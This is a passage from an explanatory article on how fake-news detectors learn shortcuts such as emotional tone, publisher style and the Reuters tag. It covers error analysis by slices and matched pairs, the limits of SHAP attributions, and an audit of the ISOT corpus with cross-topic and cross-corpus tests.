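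The model with emotion intensities got the highest score on both sets of claims, which Kelk and colleagues take as confirmation that emotionally charged style predicts the label. But if BERT could ignore the claim because of emotion in the snippets, supplying more emotion information should have made the claim less useful. On Snopes it made the claim more useful, with a difference of +0.038.

The scores are also so low that small differences mean little. Kelk and colleagues say they merged the ratings into three labels. Random guessing among three labels would score about 0.32 on PolitiFact, and no model in the table beat that with both inputs. The scores look more like results for the original five or six labels, where guessing would score much lower. Either way, the published table shows the best of many combinations without any measure of chance variation, and a gap of four points on roughly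 1,000 Snopes test claims could partly be luck.

Changing the input tests the effect of tone more directly, as it did with figures. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone, instructing it not to change any facts. They then asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model not trained on fake-news corpora, whether each version was real or fake. The table shows how many of its originally correct answers became wrong.

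| | Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop: 633 real articles, now "fake" | 260 (41%) | 299 (47%) | 81 (13%) |
| GossipCop: 267 fake articles, now "real" | 26 (10%) | 34 (13%) | 128 (48%) |
| PolitiFact: 45 real articles, now "fake" | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| PolitiFact: 22 fake articles, now "real" | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues found that any strong tone, positive or negative, made the model more likely to answer "fake", while a neutral tone made it more likely to answer "real". They had expected it to associate negative tone with fake news and positive tone with real news. Nobody had trained this model to detect fake news, so it must have picked up the association from its general training.

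An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals and found no changed facts in the ten neutral ones, but changes in three of the ten negative ones, mostly in quotations. Some of the new "fake" verdicts on negative rewrites could therefore be reactions to altered content. Altered content is a less convincing explanation for the neutral rewrites, which preserved the facts and still turned nearly half of the correct "fake" verdicts into "real". The model also performed close to chance on GossipCop before the rewriting, which suggests that tone has most influence when a detector has little else to use.

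### Tone as a reason to check

Some misinformation does work by provoking emotion, which is an argument for using emotional wording as a cue. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) supports this with an analysis of more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. In all four of its Twitter datasets, replies were more likely to contain outrage when the link came from a low-quality publisher, with odds 1.35 to 2.66 times as high (1.86 on average). The difference remained among links shared by the same users, so different audiences don't fully explain it.

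This finding is limited evidence about emotional wording because McLoughlin and colleagues measured readers' reactions, not the author's wording. A detector can use those reactions only after a post has begun to spread. The study's labels also apply to the publisher rather than the individual article.

Even if we take the average odds ratio at face value, it is too small to justify a detector labelling links as misinformation because they draw outraged replies. If 5% of links are misinformation and 20% of trustworthy links draw outraged replies, an odds ratio of 1.86 means that about 32% of misinformation links do too. Just under 8% of the links with outraged replies would then be misinformation.

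A fact-checking desk that can read only a few hundred links would still find about one and a half times as many false items by starting with the outrageous ones as by choosing at random (8% against 5%). McLoughlin and colleagues provide a better reason to start there. In their experiment, the 730 participants were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and the effect was about the same for true and false headlines. Outrage is therefore a fairly good sign that a claim will spread, and false claims do more damage when they spread.

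Mistakes also do less harm when claims are ranked for review than when they receive automatic verdicts. A fact-checker can deal with an angry correction near the top of a queue in a few minutes, whereas an automatic verdict could hide it from everyone who needed it. The desk would still have to be careful with its archive, because choosing claims by tone can create a link between tone and falsity that exists only in the archive, just as choosing them by speaker can create a link between names and falsity. Checking a small random sample of claims alongside the ranked ones would show how large that distortion is.

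## Finding a shortcut by reading the detector's mistakes

A detector that relies on a shortcut tends to make mistakes on claims where the shortcut is misleading. If it reacts to angry wording, it will flag true claims that sound angry and miss false ones that sound calm. Error analysis means looking for such patterns, and it is easy to do badly because a list of mistakes nearly always seems to contain one.

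### A procedure

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, propose three principles: define a suspected cause precisely, check it on all the examples and not only the errors, and test it by rewriting examples. For a misinformation detector, this amounts to five steps:

1. Collect the errors, keeping false positives separate from false negatives.
2. Read them and write down candidate proxies, precisely enough that a program or a second person could apply them. "Contains a word from this list of anger words" is precise enough, but "sounds emotional" isn't.
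3. Tag every test item for each candidate, including the items the detector got right. A table with a row per item and a 1 or 0 per feature is enough. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) used one for a different task, and the same tags then served for every new model.
4. For each slice, meaning the test items that share a feature, calculate the false-positive rate (the share of true claims flagged) and the false-negative rate (the share of false claims passed).
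5. Confirm the suspicion with matched pairs, which are two versions of a claim that differ only in the suspected feature.

The thousand-claim corpus described at the start, where the detector flags every emotive claim, shows why each step matters. Suppose each claim is also tagged for whether it names a politician and whether it comes from social media.

| Slice | True claims | Flagged | False-positive rate | False claims | Passed | False-negative rate |
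|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 100 | 20% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Emotive | 100 | 100 | 100% | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral | 400 | 0 | 0% | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Names a politician | 350 | 70 | 20% | 350 | 140 | 40% |
| Names no politician | 150 | 30 | 20% | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| From social media | 180 | 80 | 44% | 290 | 50 | 17% |
| From elsewhere | 320 | 20 | 6% | 210 | 150 | 71% |

The detector flags 20% of true claims whether or not they name a politician. Politicians are named in 70 of the 100 false positives and in 280 of the 400 true claims that it passed, which is 70% of each group. Someone who read only the false positives might wrongly conclude that the detector is biased against claims about politicians.

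The social media tag is harder to dismiss, since the detector flags true claims from social media about seven times as often as other true claims. But comparing slices is misleading here, because 80% of the emotive claims in this example come from social media, so the tag picks up the effect of wording. Splitting the claims by both source and wording shows that the detector flags every emotive claim and no neutral one, regardless of where it came from.

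The table also shows why the two kinds of error need separate rates. The detector is wrong about 25% of the emotive claims (100 of 400) and 33% of the neutral ones (200 of 600), so by total errors it seems to handle emotive claims better. *TACRED Revisited* (2020), which applied the procedure to software that extracts relationships from text, looked for groups with an above-average error rate. That method can find what a model is bad at, but it would miss this shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer for most emotive claims. A better sign is a slice with a high false-positive rate and a low false-negative rate, which means the detector leans towards "false" whenever the feature is present. A feature that only makes claims hard to judge would raise both rates.

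### What the errors hide

Few published error analyses go this far. Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that examined errors by hand, in samples of 50 to 200 that often made up less than 5% of the total. The categories were also vague. When Wu and colleagues asked several experts to find the errors that matched the same description, the groups they produced ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

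The main example concerns BiDAF, a system that answers questions about a passage. Four of ten experts suspected that distractors confused it, so that when asked for a person it would pick the wrong person from the passage. The errors seemed to support this, since BiDAF had chosen a wrong answer of the right type in 192 cases. But BiDAF was exactly right on 68% of all questions and 79% of those where the passage contained a possible distractor, so distractors didn't make it worse than usual.

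Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen name or number in those 192 cases with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 91 cases, switched to another wrong answer in 56, and chose the symbol itself in 45. Distractors therefore contributed to many of these errors, even though they are not a general weakness. Wu and colleagues needed both the slices and the rewriting to establish these two facts.

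Matched pairs can also find shortcuts that barely show up in the errors. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one by adding one actor's name to a few positive film reviews and another's to a few negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, and tested it on about 10,000 reviews in three versions that differed only in the actor's name.

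| | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews classified correctly | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative reviews classified correctly | 70% | 33% | 87% |

The wrong name lowered the model's accuracy by about 33 points on average. A name this rare would appear about four times in an ordinary test set the size of LIAR's (1,283 items), and someone reading the errors probably wouldn't notice it. Matched pairs only test features someone has thought of. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) tries to address this limitation by having a program search for rules that describe where a model fails.

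### Five detectors, two datasets

*Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification* (Bozarth and Budak, 2020) has the most thorough breakdown of misinformation detectors' errors. Bozarth and Budak contacted the researchers behind 17 papers and ended up with five working detectors. They tested all five on about 232,000 articles linked in tweets about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton between December 2015 and 1 January 2017, and tested the three text-based ones on 304,000 articles collected directly from news sites in 2018. In both datasets, an article's label depends on its publisher.

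The scores varied widely between tests. One detector, built on word embeddings and measures of style, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.78 on the election articles and 0.96 on the others. Another, based on word counts, scored 0.97 on the 2018 articles with a random split but only 0.72 when the test articles came from sites absent from the training data. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, so the detector had probably learned subtler habits of the publishers. Their example is the *New York Times* calling the president "Mr."

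The ranking of the detectors depended on the measure. On unseen sites in the election data, a detector that combines text with data on who shared an article came second by ROC-AUC and fourth by F1. It had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the five, so how good it is depends on whether false positives or false negatives matter more.

Bozarth and Budak then compared error rates by type of site, using the election articles and unseen sites. All five detectors wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative-leaning sites more often than articles from credible liberal-leaning ones. Four of the five wrongly flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. Credible articles about scandals were also wrongly flagged more often than those about policy or the election itself.

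When researchers compare this many slices, some differences are likely to look significant by chance. With 20 independent, irrelevant tags and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Bozarth and Budak used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below $0.05/m$, the second below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. After this correction, the difference between conservative and liberal sites remained significant for four of the five detectors.

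The HOAX detector, which classifies articles by which users share them, showed both parts of the pattern above. Its false-positive rate was 40 points higher for credible conservative sites than for credible liberal ones, and its false-negative rate was 57 points lower for conservative fake sites than for liberal ones. HOAX apparently uses a conservative audience as a sign of fake news. Another detector, which uses only style and sentiment, had a false-positive gap of 10 points and no false-negative gap, and its F1 was only slightly lower than HOAX's (0.39 against 0.42).

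Bozarth and Budak point out that the data contain far fewer liberal-leaning fake sites to learn from, which would explain how the detectors came to use the proxy. Bad labels could also explain some of the errors. The paper mentions an argument that some traditional right-leaning outlets repeated false claims from fake news sites, in which case some of the "false positives" would be misinformation that was mislabeled because the labels were assigned by publisher. Slicing can't distinguish a biased detector from a bad label, but fact-checking a sample of the flagged articles could.

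### A table made only of mistakes

In *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification*, Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues (2026) suspected that their own detectors used a shortcut. In their corpus of 5,132 headlines, all the misinformation comes from the fact-checking site TurnBackHoax and all the valid news from the politics section of DetikNews, so the source determines the label. They removed obvious giveaways, such as the tag "[SALAH]" ("false") and words like "viral" and "video". Their best model, IndoBERT, a version of BERT for Indonesian, classified 90.25% of the test headlines correctly. Three simpler models got between 87.1% and 87.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

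IndoBERT wrongly flagged 35 of the 260 valid headlines (13%) and missed 15 of the 253 false ones (6%). Yudanto and colleagues note that this imbalance, which all four models share, is consistent with a bias towards source style, but a slightly low threshold for flagging headlines would also produce it.

They sorted the 50 mistakes into four types: false headlines in a formal style, true headlines with sensational wording, headlines naming politicians who appear in both classes, and very short headlines. They give no counts and don't say how common these features are among the headlines the detector classified correctly. This is a serious gap for the politicians, because the four most frequently named ones appear 1,557 times in the corpus, so up to 30% of all headlines mention at least one of them. Even if the names had no effect on the detector, about 15 of the 50 errors could include one.

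The same gap affects their inference that length was not the main source of error, which they base on the small proportion of errors that involved very short headlines. They may well be right about the total number of errors, but that doesn't show that the model handles very short headlines well. If 2% of all headlines were very short and 6% of the errors were, the model would be wrong about very short headlines three times as often as average.

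One of the wrongly flagged headlines is about Donald Trump's delegation throwing away gifts from China, and it begins with "Heboh", roughly "uproar". Deleting sensational openings like this one from all the valid headlines and running the model again would show whether such wording triggers the flag.

Yudanto and colleagues' other evidence for a shortcut is indirect. All the models, even the simple ones, did well and made similar errors, and in early experiments whole articles gave better results than headlines. These results fit a detector that recognises two websites, but they would also fit one that had found real differences between true and false political headlines. Yudanto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the models on other sources, and they call the shortcut plausible but not verified. Their corpus can't distinguish the two explanations, because it contains no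 false headlines from DetikNews and no valid ones from TurnBackHoax.

### What attribution methods add

Instead of guessing which features matter, a developer can ask software to estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict. Two methods are common. LIME deletes words from a text at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the detector's score. SHAP starts from the difference between the text's score and the average score, and divides it among the features:

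$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score for the text, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is its average score over a reference set, and $\phi_j$ is the share that SHAP assigns to feature $j$. The results are useful for the second step of the procedure because they can suggest proxies that a person wouldn't think of, but they are much weaker evidence that the detector relies on those proxies.

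*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at showing how the output would react to a change in a feature. Suppose a detector's score depends only on how angry a text is. The score rises with anger up to a point and then falls, because the angriest training texts were corrections. If a furious text scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, SHAP must assign +0.2 to anger. Toning the text down slightly would raise its score, although the positive attribution seems to imply the opposite. A text that scores exactly 0.4 would get an attribution of zero, however sharply a small edit would change its score.

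Bilodeau and colleagues instead suggest querying the model many times with altered inputs, as a matched-pair test does. Their result doesn't cover linear models, where attributions show the direction of an effect.

Even for a linear model, ranking features by SHAP can miss a shortcut. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, trained a logistic regression on news articles labelled by publisher. Its accuracy fell from 84% on a random split to 74% on unseen publishers, so it was partly recognising publishers. When they compared the model's weights with SHAP's ranking, only 35% to 40% of the top 50 features matched. Names of outlets such as AP, Natural News and Breitbart were among the 50 largest weights but missing from SHAP's top 50, which contained many words like "in", "had" and "the", although "the" ranked 6,557th by weight.

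Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text. A simpler explanation is that the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model, SHAP's value for a word is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $x_j$ the word's value in this text and $\bar{x}_j$ its average value. To rank the words, Bašić and colleagues averaged the size of $\phi_j$ over all the articles. With invented figures, a word with a weight of 6 and a value of 0.1 in 2% of articles averages about 0.024. A word like "the", with a weight of only 0.5 but a value that typically differs from its average by 0.06, gets 0.03 and ranks higher. The outlet's name matters a great deal in the few articles that contain it, and SHAP's average over the corpus hides that. Someone looking for shortcuts should therefore also rank words by their effect in the texts where they occur.

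Other tests of attribution methods are also discouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The values had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no significant correlation with its direction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested whether several attribution methods uncovered word-based shortcuts, and found that settings other researchers had dismissed as inferior sometimes worked better. Before trusting a method to find unknown shortcuts, a developer can plant a known one, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, and check whether the method finds it.

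A correct attribution shows that a detector relies on a feature, but not that the feature is a shortcut. Parves and Shill found that a score based on the speaker's record had the most influence on their LIAR detector, but this did not establish whether the score contained the label the model was predicting.

### When the gap is memorisation

Some researchers look for shortcuts in the gap between training and test scores. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained nine kinds of classifier on the text of LIAR's statements, with all six labels. These are five of the nine:

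| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 24.9% | 75 |
| Extra Trees | 99.8% | 25.7% | 74 |
| Support vector machine | 80.5% | 25.3% | 55 |
| Decision tree | 63.6% | 25.1% | 39 |
| AdaBoost | 23.6% | 23.0% | 1 |

Hasan and colleagues call the large gaps evidence of shortcut learning. They suggest that the models memorised names and slogans that did not help with new statements. They say they ran no counterfactual tests, which alter statements to see whether the verdicts change.

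Geirhos and colleagues call a rule overfitted if it fails on new examples from the same source, whereas a shortcut still works on them. LIAR's training and test statements come from the same collection, so the gap between XGBoost's results on the two is evidence of overfitting rather than a shortcut. With enough decision trees, XGBoost can fit nearly every training statement individually, including incidental details of its wording.

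If these models did learn a shortcut, its effect would be in the accuracy that carried over to the test set. Always guessing the most common label gets about 21% on LIAR's test set, so a shortcut could account for at most four or five points of XGBoost's 24.9%. The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't show whether those points come from a shortcut. It ranges from 1 to 75 points in the table, while test accuracy stays between 23% and 26%. The rule that flags emotive claims is a pure shortcut, yet it has no gap, because it is right 70% of the time on both training and test data.

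The distinction affects what a developer should do next, because simpler models or more data of the same kind can reduce overfitting but would not remove a correlation that runs through the whole corpus. The mistake in terminology does not undermine Hasan and colleagues' practical conclusion that detectors need outside evidence to judge short political statements, since none of their nine classifiers did much better than guessing the most common label.

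A detector that scores 99% on both the training and test sets is more likely to be using a shortcut than one that drops to 25% on the test set. It also makes very few mistakes, which leaves little for error analysis. If the shortcut matches the label in every example in the corpus, there may be no mistakes at all.

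## Finding a shortcut by removing inputs: an audit of the ISOT corpus

Researchers can test a detector that makes almost no mistakes by running an ablation, in which they remove part of the input, retrain the detector and measure how far its score drops. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (September 2026), Verma ran a series of ablations on ISOT and then tested the same kind of detector on data that differed from its training set.

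Verma kept the main detectors simple to see which words mattered and delete them. Each detector feeds TF-IDF values for up to 50,000 words and word pairs to a linear classifier. The best of four classifiers, the passive-aggressive one, reached an F1 of 0.9905 on 7,766 test articles, with 24 false positives and 44 false negatives. Logistic regression, which Verma used for the ablations, scored 0.9814. Verma also shuffled the labels at random and trained again to check for a bug that leaks the labels. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, about what chance would give, so the high scores don't come from such a bug. All the tests with linear classifiers took about 12 minutes on one processor.

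### Three giveaways

ISOT labels every article with a subject. The real articles use only "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones use six other values, such as "left-news" and "US_News". A metadata-only baseline, a classifier given only the subject, scored an F1 of 1.000, so any detector with access to the subject field can get a perfect score without using the article itself.

The second giveaway is the tag "(Reuters)" in the text. It appears in 99.21% of the truthful articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, although the ISOT research lab describes the truthful articles as coming from "different legitimate news sites". A rule that labels an article real if it contains the tag and fake otherwise would be right about 99.6% of the time.

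The third is duplication. Verma found 6,251 repeated articles, nearly all of them fake. With an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) appeared word for word in the training set, so a detector could classify those correctly by memorizing them.

| What logistic regression received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, unchanged | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
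| Title and body, Reuters tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma attributes the 1.21-point fall, from 0.9935 to 0.9814, to removing all three giveaways. But the detector that scored 0.9935 already had no access to the subject field, so the fall comes only from removing the tag and the duplicates.

Verma retrained the detector after each removal, so it could fall back on other cues that predict the same label. The ablation therefore measures how easily the detector can replace an input, rather than how much the detector had used it. The Reuters tag nearly determines the label, and removing it lowered the score by half a point, so the articles must contain a great deal of other information that separates the two groups.

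### A thousand words fewer

Verma looked for that remaining signal in two ways. One was a small-sample baseline, which trains the detector on a fraction of the data. With 135 articles, F1 was 0.680, not much better than the 0.63 from labeling every article fake. With 271 it was 0.870, and with 543, or 2% of the training set, it was 0.933. If a word-counting program can separate the two classes after training on a few hundred articles, it is probably relying on something other than whether they are true.

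For the other, a deletion baseline, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights, deleted the strongest from the vocabulary along with every word pair containing them, and measured F1 again.

| Strongest words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The score's slow decline in this table means that the information is spread over thousands of weak clues. A score that depended on a few words would have collapsed early. A linear classifier adds such clues together, which amounts to multiplying odds. Suppose an article contains 50 words that are each 1.2 times more likely in Reuters copy than elsewhere. If the words were independent, the combined odds would be $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,000 to 1. Real words carry overlapping information, so the true odds are lower, but deleting any one word still changes little.

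The strongest words for "real" include "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, which reflect a news agency's habit of attributing quotes and dating events. The strongest words for "fake" include "video", "watch", "featured", "image" and "getty", which are common on web pages. Verma calls the result a register, meaning a way of writing that belongs to a particular setting. Some of the signal is topic, since "Obama", "Hillary", "GOP" and "minister" are also among the top twenty words.

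Changing the features made almost no difference. Across nine versions, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary did best. Using only headlines gave an F1 of 0.927. False stories may still differ from true ones in many small ways unrelated to house style, such as exaggeration. Separating those differences from house style requires data in which the style or the subject matter changes.

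### New topics and new dates

For the first such test, Verma trained the detector on Reuters's US politics articles and on the fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set held Reuters's world news and the fake articles under the other three subjects. For the second, Verma sorted the articles by date, trained on the earliest 70% and tested on the latest 20%. These are the results for the passive-aggressive classifier:

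| | Random split | New topics | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.701 | 0.967 |
| Recall | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1, base rate matched to the random split | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9809 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
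| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |

F1 fell by 18.4 points on new topics. The detector may have become worse at telling fake articles from legitimate ones, its threshold may not have suited the new articles, or the lower base rate of fake articles may have reduced the score. When fake articles are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the articles flagged, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

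To remove the effect of the base rate, Verma kept all the fake test articles and drew a random subset of the real ones, which brought the share of fake articles back to 46.1%. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427. Verma concludes that most of the 18.4 points came from the changed base rate and a badly placed threshold.

That gives the base rate too much of the blame. The published figures imply that the detector flagged 0.6% of real articles in the random split and 5.5% on new topics, about ten times as many. Combining each set of error rates with each base rate gives four F1 scores:

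| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Error rates from new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

At the original error rates, the lower base rate alone would have reduced F1 by less than 2 points. F1 fell by nearly 14 because the detector also flagged far more real articles, and the two effects multiply. The split by date supports this, where the base rate is slightly lower still but F1 fell by only 1.3 points.

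The threshold explains part of the rest. With the best possible threshold for the new topics, F1 would have been 0.8887, which recovers about 8 of the 18 points, but choosing that threshold would require labelled articles on those topics. The best threshold on the split by date gives an F1 of 0.9809 at almost the same base rate, so most of the remaining gap arises because the scores of real and fake articles overlap more on the new topics.

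Average precision, which needs no threshold, fell by 5.2 points. Verma treats it as independent of the base rate, but it does depend on it, because random scores would get about 0.46 in the random split and 0.12 on new topics. The split by date has the same disadvantage and lost only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the 5.2-point drop reflects worse performance rather than the lower base rate. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, also fell. The chance that a random real article looks more fake than a random fake one rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 78.

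That is still a very good ranking, and the test may explain why. The real articles on new topics also come from Reuters, so the detector could still use the house style it had learned. A split by publisher would be a harder test, but this version of ISOT doesn't record which site each fake article came from. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, ran such a test on other news corpora, and every model they tried lost more than 10% in accuracy when no site appeared in both the training and test data.

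Researchers often recommend splitting by date as a more realistic test than a random split, but on ISOT it would have missed the shortcut completely. Verma attributes this to publishers keeping the same habits throughout 2016 and 2017. On other corpora, scores can fall on later articles. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on NELA-GT-2019, a corpus of news articles labelled by publisher. The model's macro-F1 was 0.787 on articles from the same edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, although the 2020 edition also covers about twice as many sources.

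### A larger model

The word-counting classifier may have used style only because it can't represent much else, so Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, which has about 66 million weights and takes word order and context into account.

| | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| Validation F1, trained for the new-topics test | 0.9928 | 0.9995 |
| F1, new topics | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
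| F1, new topics, base rate matched | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| F1, new topics, best possible threshold | 0.8887 | 0.8023 |
| Average precision, new topics | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT does better inside the corpus but much worse outside it. Its F1 of 0.26 there is barely above the 0.21 from labeling every article fake. It caught 99.9% of the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of Reuters's world news as fake. It may have learned to recognize Reuters's coverage of US politics and labeled everything else fake.

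DistilBERT's scores still ranked the articles fairly well, so a higher threshold would have avoided much of the loss in performance. But the developer would have had no reason to look for one, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on the validation set. That set covers the same topics as the training set, since in real use there are no labelled articles from the new topics yet. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds. F1 averaged 0.9999 on validation and 0.26 on new topics, and in every run DistilBERT's average precision was lower than the linear classifier's.

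The comparison is flawed because the linear classifier received only letters, while DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits. Verma argues that this difference favours DistilBERT and so can't explain why it did worse on new topics. But punctuation is part of a publisher's house style, and cues that help inside the corpus may mislead outside it. Running DistilBERT on the letters-only text would show whether the extra characters caused its worse performance.

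Earlier comparisons suggest how often researchers could pick the wrong model this way. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) compared 19 methods on three datasets, and BERT-type models did best on all three. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained six language models and six older classifiers on the headlines or short statements from five corpora. On ISOT, the language models reached 98.5% to 99.9% accuracy and the older classifiers 85% to 95%. When Iceland tested each model on the other four corpora, most of the language models' F1 scores fell to around 50 out of 100, and two of the older classifiers did best overall.

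That looks like the same reversal, but the scoring may explain part of it. One of the two winners, AdaBoost, did especially well on two corpora where 75% and 66% of the items are true, and Iceland points out that it must have answered "true" for many of them. The paper doesn't specify which class is positive. If it is "true", a program that always answered "true" would score 86 and 80 on those corpora, where AdaBoost's lowest score is 74.8. Verma's result is therefore still the better evidence that a larger model can use a shortcut more thoroughly, though it rests on one model and one corpus.

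### Other corpora

In the last test, Verma trained each model on all 38,826 de-duplicated ISOT articles and ran it on 1,267 statements from LIAR, grouped into fake and real. ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT; random guessing gives 0.5. All three models were less accurate than labeling every statement real, which would be right 56.4% of the time.

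LIAR is a poor test of whether skills learned on ISOT transfer, although Verma calls this the decisive test. With two labels, the best of the nine classifiers that Hasan and colleagues trained on LIAR itself was right only 62.4% of the time, so a model trained on ISOT could be expected to beat the baseline by a few points at most. The average LIAR statement also has 18 words, while the average ISOT article has 415. A model could therefore fail on LIAR because the statements are short, even if it had learned something useful about articles.

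Verma lists a test on articles from another corpus as future work. Kishi and colleagues had published such a test in March 2026. They trained BERT on each of four corpora and tested it on three of them. FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment news, and the corpus they call Kaggle is mostly political articles.

| Trained on | Macro-F1 on ISOT | On Kaggle | On FakeNewsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.354 | 0.224 |
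| Kaggle | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.482 | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.961 | 0.671 | 0.600 |

This is stronger evidence than the LIAR result, because the model is both trained and tested on articles, and other models do transfer. The ISOT model's accuracy on Kaggle was 54.8%. A program that reached that accuracy by giving every article the same label would have a macro-F1 of 0.548/1.548, which is exactly 0.354, so the model seems to have put almost all the Kaggle articles in one class. On FakeNewsNet, where about three quarters of the articles are real, its accuracy was 28.5%, so it must have labelled most of the real ones fake. DistilBERT made the same error on Reuters's world news.

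The model trained on NELA-GT-2019 transferred best, even though the corpus labels articles by publisher, so a particular article's label may be wrong. The corpus has 261 sources, so no single house style marks an article as real. It is also far larger than the others, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and source variety.

### Why training can't tell the rules apart

Verma traces all these failures to a gap in the corpus, which shows up when the articles are sorted by source and label:

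| | Labelled real | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 21,417 | 0 |
| Flagged websites | 0 | 23,481 |

Consider two rules. One calls an article real if it is written like Reuters copy, and the other calls it real if what it reports is true. Training looks for the rule $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training articles,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(d_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is an article, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum contains nothing about a rule except its answers on the training articles. If the two rules give the same answer on every one of them, they have the same loss, whatever penalty the developer chooses. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the data can't identify which rule is the right one. Training then settles on the easier rule, which is style. More articles of the same kind would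 only add to the two cells that are already full. A larger model doesn't help either, since it just fits the easy rule more exactly.

The problem in ISOT is somewhat worse than this argument assumes, because the labels follow the publisher. If a tenth of the flagged websites' articles are accurate, a detector that judged truth perfectly would disagree with the label on about 2,350 articles and score 94.8%, while one that recognised Reuters perfectly would score 100%. Training would therefore push a detector toward the shortcut even if both rules were equally easy to learn.

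The argument applies to what a detector can learn from the corpus alone. A model can also use knowledge from its earlier training or look up evidence, and Verma does not rule out that some model or training method could learn to judge truth from ISOT. DistilBERT's earlier training did not lead it to do so.

A direct test needs true and false articles in the same house style, which ISOT lacks. Xiao and Mayer (2023) created such a set for *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection. To test a neural network that another team had trained on ISOT, where it was 99.5% accurate, they collected 100 new articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times*. In half of each set they changed names, negated verbs and altered statistics, making the articles false without changing their style.

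The network was right about half the time on both sets. It accepted 71% of the unedited *New York Times* articles and 73.5% of the falsified ones, so changing the facts made almost no difference to its classifications. The detailed Reuters figures contradict each other. The network accepted 73% of the 100 original articles but reportedly rejected every unedited article in the half-edited set, which came from the same 100.

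Any text-only detector would struggle here, because a swapped name or figure usually leaves no trace in the wording. The experiment shows that the 99.5% score was a poor measure of how well the detector could tell true articles from false ones, but it doesn't show that a better corpus would have produced a better text-only detector. To fill the empty cells in the training data as well, Verma suggests collecting articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted and pairing them with sound articles from the same outlet on the same topic.

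## Reversing the correlations, and training against them

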